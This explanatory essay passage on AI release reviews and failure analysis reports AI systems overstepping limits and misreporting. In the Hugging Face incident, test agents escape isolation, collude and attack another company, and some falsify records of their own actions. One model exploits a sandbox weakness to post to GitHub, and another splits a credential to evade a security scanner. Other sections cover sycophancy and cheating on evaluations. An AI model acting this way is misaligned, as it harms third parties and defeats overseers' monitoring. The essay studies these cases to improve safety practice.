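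Large websites already work partly on this principle. Their reliability engineers set an "error budget", an amount of failure the company agrees to tolerate. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds that, the team stops launching new features until the service is stable again. Kroll and colleagues credit the method's success largely to managers who commit to the limit before they have a launch to protect. They also point out that the method suits failures a company can accept in moderation. An error budget could make sense for the refund shop's late replies, at ten a day for example, but not for leaked addresses.

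### Visible, reversible and small at first

Learning from use works best for failures that start small and that the team can see and undo. The refund agent's faults vary a good deal in all three respects.

| Failure | Will the shop see it? | Can it undo the damage? | Does it start small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy greeting | Yes, within hours | Yes | Yes |
| Same refund paid twice | Yes, when it checks its accounts | Usually | Yes |
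| Refund paid to an impostor | Only after a complaint or an audit | Rarely | Until fraudsters share the trick |
| Address given to a stranger | Perhaps never | No | Few people, but possibly grave harm |

A team can fix clumsy greetings after they show up in use, but it would be reckless to wait for the first leaked address before guarding against leaks. The team can sort failures this way without knowing which will happen. It needs only a rough idea of what each would do, which people can often judge better than its probability.

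Real cases can meet one condition and fail another. When OpenAI's 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering, users noticed quickly, and the company began withdrawing it within days. But the update had already reached very many people, and OpenAI could not take back any advice they had followed. Epic's sepsis tool did worse, because a doctor who gets no alert has no reason to suspect there should have been one. Hospitals could find the missed cases only by comparing the tool's alerts with patients' later diagnoses.

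A team can also change its product so that more failures meet the conditions. If the shop holds each refund for 24 hours, it can cancel a wrong payment, even one whose cause nobody foresaw. If it emails the registered account holder about every refund, the real customer can report an impostor the same day. Giving the agent only 5% of requests for the first month limits the damage further, though a sample that small will miss rare failures.

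Some of these measures depend on anticipation. A team that had never considered impostors might send the confirmation to whatever address the person in the chat supplied, so the warning would go to the impostor. Foresight and resilience are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, because a team needs enough foresight to know where to send warnings, even if it can't predict what will trigger them.

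### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. No customer was using the agents at the time, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to join the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that the agents driving the effort had often received impossible tasks and had started looking for ways to cheat. The attack seems to have been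 mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway, partly to help their "peers".

The failure started small, and people saw parts of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May, when one asked the others for a missing file. Later that month, an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the board, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face four days later. OpenAI did not discover what was happening until 19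 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion.

By then, OpenAI could shut down the agents and help Hugging Face replace stolen credentials, but it could not reverse all of the damage because agents had already copied some private data to a public page. The failure had also grown too quickly for a slow response. When the agents rebuilt their message board on 8 July, more than 50 joined within hours, and hundreds were attacking Hugging Face three days later.

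Releasing the models to customers would probably not have taught OpenAI about this danger in time. The company later found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Customers would therefore have seen a much better-behaved system than the one in the tests. Learning from use shows how a system behaves in the form its users encounter, but a frontier lab also runs models in other forms, with fewer safeguards, before release.

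A defender of resilience could point out that OpenAI learned from the failure. It paused some training, strengthened the isolation of its test systems and now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. The monitors already existed in July but did not cover these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitors it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the failure harmed another company, and OpenAI had opportunities in May and June to learn the same lesson with less harm.

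The three methods might have helped OpenAI use those opportunities. An FMEA worksheet could have included agents escaping their test environment, though before May someone might have given that a low occurrence score. STPA seems a better fit, because much of the failure lay in commands and feedback. Staff had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand its significance, and nobody gave the command to stop. A premortem in June might have brought together the staff who had seen the board and the people planning the next tests. This is easier to say with hindsight, and the same methods would have produced many worries that came to nothing.

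METR's account has its own limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions to answer, but OpenAI chose the period to investigate and could redact confidential information. With more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the history of missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. The company had little reason to invent such an unflattering history, but outsiders can't tell whether it is complete.

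The investigators also found signs that such failures could become harder to see. At least a fifth of the agents in their data showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some part of them. The falsifications they found were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Still, they could also deceive a monitor that reads the same records, and a lab that relies on learning from small failures has to be able to see them. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get", a personal view that nobody can yet check.

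OpenAI has since changed how staff must respond when they see an alert. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, they could let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

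## How release reviews weigh good scores against warnings

On the last day before launch, the refund team meets to decide whether its agent should go live. The product manager's chart shows that the completion rate has risen from 80% to 85%, and customers in a small trial rated the new version higher than the old one. An engineer who has read 200 transcripts says the agent seems too easy to persuade, but can't quantify the problem.

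The outcome may depend on who has to prove their case. If the team launches unless someone shows that the agent is unsafe, the engineer loses the argument. If it waits until someone shows that the agent is safe enough, the manager loses, because a completion rate doesn't measure how the agent handles pressure. The two rules lead to different decisions only when there isn't good evidence either way, and with a new kind of failure, often nobody has run the relevant test.

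No team could apply the stricter rule to everything, because ruling out one rare failure can take tens of thousands of test conversations, and someone can always think of another failure. But a team can apply the stricter rule to a short list of dangers and the more lenient rule to the rest. OpenAI's reviews worked roughly this way in early 2025. A model that failed the company's tests for dangerous misuse could not launch, but someone who disliked a model's personality had to persuade the people who wanted to release it not to.

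### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released five major updates to it in under a year. The April update combined several changes, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users.

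A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.74. If a change raises their share to 30%, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.76. Two such changes together raise the share to 40%, and the flattering answer then wins by 0.78 to 0.74, even though testing either change alone would have revealed no problem.

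In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI reviewed a ChatGPT update. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update, then ran an A/B test with some users on the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. When the company began tracking usage in 2023, some staff had asked why it mattered whether people used the product.

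HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, and the team said the model felt off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

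Both accounts could be true if the testers named the problem among themselves and the decision makers heard only a complaint about tone. But in OpenAI's account, the company's mistake was giving too little weight to a hunch, while in the newspaper's account, staff had already identified the fault, and their diagnosis either didn't reach the decision makers or didn't change their minds.

OpenAI launched HH, a version of ChatGPT, because trial users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had told its staff and the public that ChatGPT should avoid it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

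The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately that ChatGPT was praising everything, including one user's mock proposal for a soggy cereal cafe. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's instructions that night to limit the praise. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback was also a release decision, and it had a similar weakness. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was probably better than HH, and restoring it was quick. Still, OpenAI returned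 a model with a known fault to hundreds of millions of people partly because it scored well.

The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't have been involved in most of these cases, and the count doesn't show how many people would have had a crisis anyway. But the cases show a kind of harm that a too-agreeable model could contribute to and that thumbs-up ratings were unlikely to reveal.

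OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. Its most important promise was to let behaviour problems block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when an A/B test looks good. That moves some of the burden of proof onto those who want to launch, but someone still has to decide how strong an impression must be to block a release.

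### What a reasonable reviewer could have done

There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's decision. Testers' objections can reflect personal taste, and a company that let any tester's unease override measurements would rarely release anything. If the same testers had called every earlier update "off", their warning about HH would have been weak evidence of a problem.

The A/B test, however, was no answer to this particular warning. A flattering model may do better in such a test precisely because it flatters. To see what follows, suppose one update in five makes the model noticeably more flattering, so the odds that a given update does so are 1 to 4 before any evidence arrives. Suppose also that flattering updates win the A/B test 70% of the time and sound ones 60%, and that testers object to 60% of flattering updates and 15% of sound ones. If the two pieces of evidence are independent,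 a reviewer who has a good A/B result and an objection should put the odds at

1/4 × 70/60 × 60/15 ≈ 1.17

or a probability of about 54%. Without the A/B result, it would have been 50%. The good result should therefore have made the reviewer slightly more worried about flattery, though it was still evidence that users liked the model. With fussier testers, who object to half of all sound updates, the probability falls to about 26%.

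Neither figure would justify cancelling the update, but a reviewer could have asked for a few more days to run a test. Staff could have collected answers from HH and the existing model to the same 200 prompts, hidden which model wrote each one, and asked colleagues which answer in each pair was more flattering. If HH was more flattering 60% of the time, this test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting it. At three minutes a pair, the reading would have taken ten hours.

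The delay is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C

where p is the probability that the update is flattering, q is the chance that the check reveals it, H is the cost of a bad launch and C is the cost of waiting. With p at 54% and q at 80%, waiting is the better choice unless the delay would cost more than 43% as much as a bad launch. With the fussier testers, the threshold is about 21%. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not planned much of an announcement, so a few days' delay would probably have cost it far less than that.

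This was harder than it looks in hindsight, because a review may raise dozens of vague concerns and a team can't design a new test for each. But the concern about HH deserved one of the few extra tests a team could run, because OpenAI had just started rewarding the model for user approval, and a researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models as early as 2021. A reviewer could pick out such cases by asking whether the suspected fault would raise the team's metrics. An agent that is easily persuaded will complete more refunds and get better ratings from customers, so the refund team's good results aren't evidence against its engineer's concern either.

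An A/B test can also miss a harm that affects few users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 ChatGPT users, but a trial with 10,000 users would include only about seven of them. Even if the new version made all seven worse, their ratings would hardly change the average.

### Code Orange

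GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack, Turley wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

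A team could meet that goal without bringing back flattery, for example by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, and OpenAI says it regards returning users as a sign that the product is useful. By then, OpenAI had also promised to test for sycophancy. But HH had done well on nearly the same measure six months earlier. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harms them. Either way, a release review can't conclude from a rise in daily use that users are better off.

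### How long reviewers get

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Testers reportedly had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a newer and more capable model (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Critics also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions of its models instead of the versions it released.

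OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the intermediate versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published records give a more mixed picture. The table's figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, for which miclchen used an AI model to collect figures from labs' and testers' documents and then spot-checked them.

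| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
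| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR had more time to test o3 than the newspaper's account suggests, and about as much to test GPT-5 a few months later. The table doesn't show a steady decline, partly because it compares different testers, and labs often publish no figure. But every testing period in it is shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks. A lab's own staff may have more time.

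Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken a long time to develop. This weakens OpenAI's argument about automation. A lab can run existing tests faster by adding computers, but someone still has to notice that a new model behaves oddly and work out how to test it. For the same reason, another month of OpenAI's existing tests might not have exposed HH.

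By July 2026, some testers were again saying that they got days instead of weeks to test models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said these problems arise because labs give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

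Even with enough time, testers may not get a clear result. Before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's frequent cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, but still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

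Some system cards, the safety documents that labs publish with their models, discuss the warnings that reviewers had to weigh. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and more prone to overstep when operating a computer, but said neither change was large enough to affect the decision to release it. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to criticise a near-final draft of the safety assessment. The model's criticism was that Anthropic had assembled the assessment under time pressure, with less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed, according to All Things How, a technology site.

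Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such criticism, and a reviewer could reasonably accept thinner evidence for a small upgrade. But if labs regularly release models under these conditions and nothing goes wrong, thin evidence may come to seem sufficient.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Sociologists call it the normalization of deviance when an organisation breaks one of its own safety norms so often without disaster that people stop seeing the practice as a breach. Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI labs in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

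Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had found eroded rings after earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and staff came to treat the damage as acceptable. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because freezing weather might make the seals fail. They had no flight data from a launch that cold. Managers overruled them, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

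NASA had once expected engineers to show that a launch was safe, but by 1986 those who wanted to delay had to show that it was unsafe. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe and did not knowingly trade lives for a schedule. This implies that replacing a few reckless managers won't solve the problem.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift, including production pressure, which makes safety checks look like obstacles. NASA had already postponed the launch several times. At OpenAI, the equivalent would be competition for users and the resulting targets.

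Past success can give false assurance. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster, but 24 successes rule out only failure rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence. AI labs have an additional problem because each new model differs from the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based part of the case for release on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model that the company had already released and judged to pose very low risk. The comparison is sensible if that judgement was right, but any error in it carries over to the assessment of Opus 5. Comparisons can also hide gradual change. If each of ten successive models is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth is about 2.6 times as risky as the model that preceded the first.

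Information may also fail to reach the people who decide, a problem Vaughan called structural secrecy. Dividing work among teams is enough to cause it, even if nobody hides anything. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman passed them on to colleagues. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. A former employee told Obsolete, an AI newsletter, that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it.

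The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Frontier labs mostly write and apply their own release rules, and outsiders have limited power to correct them. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the UK government's testing. The testers could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI had no duty to follow their advice.

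The GPT-4o case partly fits this pattern. It involved pressure, a good record that seemed reassuring, and warnings that weakened as they moved up to decision-makers. But normalization of deviance requires a standard that people gradually stop applying, and OpenAI had never made sycophancy a reason to block a launch, so the missing test was closer to an oversight. Unlike NASA, OpenAI could also reverse its mistake in days.

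### What three disasters can't show

Barkett and colleagues studied *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and acknowledge that they show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

Studying only disasters is a serious limitation because it can't show whether the four mechanisms caused them. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 large projects show all four mechanisms, 200 don't, and 1% of each group ends in disaster. Someone who studied only the ten disasters would find the mechanisms in eight of them and might blame the mechanisms, although projects without them failed just as often. A fair test would need a count of drifting organisations that never had an accident, but those organisations attract few investigators and rarely open their records. Barkett and colleagues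 also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalization in every industry it covered, from healthcare to rail. That makes it more likely that AI labs drift too, but a condition found everywhere doesn't help much in predicting which organisation will fail.

Barkett and colleagues also recognise other weak points in the analogy. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, while it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI labs also employ people to worry about these dangers, to a greater extent than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Barkett and colleagues respond that awareness doesn't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

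One way to tell drift from learning is to look at what came before a lab changed its rules. A change that follows a discovery about safety suggests learning, while a loosening that follows a competitor's move suggests drift. By that test, OpenAI's promises after the GPT-4o update look like learning, as do the controls it added after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause, which it explained partly by its rivals' behaviour, looks more like drift. A handful of examples can't show which is more common, but anyone could collect the published versions of these policies and check what preceded each change.

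Barkett and colleagues recommend a staged release in which each expansion requires new evidence of safety, and the person who can stop it doesn't answer to the person who wants to ship. An ordinary staged release may instead expand automatically until someone objects. Under their rule, HH would have stayed with its small group of trial users until someone had checked its responses to them. The recommendation is worth following whenever a short delay would do much less harm than a bad launch, regardless of how often drift causes disasters.

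### Models at work before the review

A release review usually decides whether the public may use a model, but the lab's own staff may already have used it for weeks. Alan Chan of the research group GovAI warned of models running inside labs before much safety testing, with some safeguards switched off (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also ran without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies.

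Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to help with hacking, so OpenAI gives some outside testers versions with fewer safeguards. But testing a dangerous ability this way requires strong protection around the model, and someone has to approve that protection before the test starts.

Internal use can expose faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes faults in the long-running model whose internal use the company paused. Staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them to GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results to GitHub. In another task, it split a login credential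 in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added safeguards and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is a good example of a lab learning from a model's use while few people were using it. However, other people had copied the model's method from GitHub before OpenAI closed the submission, so the incident was not fully contained.

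OpenAI's rules already called for protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour before heavy internal use of any model it rates as "High" risk, but some experts questioned whether those protections were properly in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

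OpenAI moved part of its review earlier for GPT-6 Astra. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, followed by a restricted period before staff could use it more widely as a coding agent. Monitors alerted people who could stop the model's work, and OpenAI paused any work that didn't meet the new requirements. Others want outsiders involved at this stage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) proposes embedding evaluators in the lab, and annawang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a minimum testing period before internal use.

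An earlier review has less evidence, since nobody has used the model yet, and the people waiting for approval are often the lab's own researchers. The review also depends heavily on the monitors. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding its misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies. But if a later model shows far fewer such faults, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer with a clean monitoring record would then need to know how the lab had trained the model and whether the monitors still caught faults that staff had planted.

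## Rules and incentives that move effort toward failure analysis

Release reviewers can weigh only the evidence they are given, and a team that has done little failure analysis will have little to give them. Some companies try to increase failure analysis before the review by making launches depend on a failure count, tying pay to safety, reserving staff and computing power, or letting outsiders inspect their work. Governments have added legal duties. All of these can increase failure analysis, but a team under pressure can usually comply without doing much more of it.

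### Error budgets

Under an error budget, a team stops new launches once its service has used up its allowed downtime. The sample policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) counts failures over the previous four weeks and exempts only security fixes and the most urgent repairs from the freeze. It also requires a written review of any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget.

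Under this rule, developers who care mainly about new features have a reason to prevent failures, because failures block their launches. In the two-task model, failure analysis now helps the team get something it wants.

Suppose the shop will tolerate 100 late or unanswered replies from its refund agent in any 30 days. The agent normally produces two a day, or 60 in total. New instructions then raise the number to 27 a day, and the 30-day total reaches 110 on the second day. Even if the team fixes the fault that night, the total stays at 110 until the first bad day drops out of the count four weeks later. Two bad days have stopped the team from launching anything for almost a month, which makes a few hours of testing beforehand seem worthwhile.

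An error budget can't protect anyone from a failure that the shop can't undo. Say the shop sets a limit of one leaked address per 100,000 conversations. With 10,000 conversations a month, that allows one leak every ten months. An agent that leaks at three times that rate would still have a 74% chance of no leaks in a given month, so the count would usually give no warning. When a leak did occur, launches would stop, but a stranger would already have the address. For this kind of failure, the shop could instead budget for near misses, which are more common than leaks and do no harm. A near miss might be an attempt by the agent to open a customer record it didn't need, which the access controls blocked.

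The easiest way to evade an error budget is to look for fewer failures. A payment to an impostor counts only after someone finds it, so a team that audits 50 payments a month instead of 500 will find about a tenth as many impostors and can keep launching. The shop should therefore let the finance department decide how many payments to audit. The evidence that error budgets work comes mostly from engineers describing their own companies, and it concerns outages, which are much easier to count than wrongful refunds.

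### Pay and named responsibility

Microsoft has tried paying people to put security first. In 2024, a US government review board called the company's security culture inadequate after hackers had broken into officials' email accounts. That June, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual performance part of senior leaders' bonuses, and that every employee's twice-yearly review would cover it.

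The bonus is a small part of what the leaders earn. In the year ending June 2024, Microsoft paid its chief executive, Satya Nadella, about $79.1 million, including a $5.2 million cash bonus. Nadella had asked the board to cut the bonus partly because of the security failures, and it would otherwise have been about twice as large. Most of his other pay was stock, whose value depends on how investors view the whole company. Including security in everyone's review may matter more, because reviews influence promotions far below the top.

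In September 2024, Microsoft reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on its security programme. But the new bonus rules had applied for less than three months, and the board's criticism and pressure from angry government customers could explain the change without them. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations' SharePoint servers through flaws that Microsoft's first patches had not fully fixed. Neither the number of engineers nor this one episode shows whether the pay scheme worked.

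A safety bonus can also reward the wrong behavior. If the shop paid its engineers for every month without a known payment to an impostor, they would earn more by not looking for such payments. It could instead reward them for serious faults found before launch, with someone outside the team judging their severity. Engineers might then split one fault into five reports, but that is easier to detect than a failure to look for faults.

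*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how responsibility can influence behavior when no pay is involved. AI agents built software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because catching 95% of cases required treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up.

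A single agent usually chose more safety than a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The researchers tried changes to the team, including code reviews, a group chat and a message telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap.

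Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over the ordinary team across the models. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

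| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The lead seems to have helped mainly because somebody now checked the whole system. The document barely increased checking, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious with their own parts.

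The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gain. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller, and the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models. Still, the failure of "everyone is responsible" resembles what IBM's developers said about risks that nobody owned, and bonuses can't explain the difference because agents don't receive them.

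A company could appoint a lead without granting the authority that the lead in the experiment had. That lead could rewrite anyone's code, while many of the ethics staff in earlier interviews could only advise. On the refund team, a lead with equivalent authority would be an engineer who can change the agent's tools and instructions and postpone the launch. A human lead would also have to resist pressure from colleagues who want to ship, which the experiment didn't test.

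### Reserved time and compute

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The company moved the start from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that contain the trained model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

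Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is only about 2% of its staff at the end of September, but it is a large number compared with the size of existing safety teams. Mentat's figures implied that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them in the spring. If 100 people stay on safety work for the six weeks, they will add roughly 12 person-years of work before the training run begins.

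The company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This gives staff time to find faults in the model before it helps build its successor.

Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the estimated delay is short because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause.

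The same model gives more weight to the waiting period, provided that Anthropic keeps it throughout a period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

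These are medians from very wide ranges, and the forecast for the longer wait relies on a generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. In practice, a lab could weaken a waiting period by deciding that an upgrade was too small to count as a new model. Staff could also weaken it by using the new model for ordinary product work whose results speed up research.

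Two or three days is a fair estimate of how much the training delay slows AI, but a poor measure of how much safety work it makes possible. Some of that work is far more useful before training than after it. For example, better security for the model's weights doesn't help if someone has already copied them. The delay should be judged by what the staff finish before January, which outsiders will need to know. Lifland thinks that the measures don't go nearly far enough, and that making the risks very small requires many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

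*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading doesn't show why people bought, but the rise weakens the argument that investors will punish a listed company for delaying a release.

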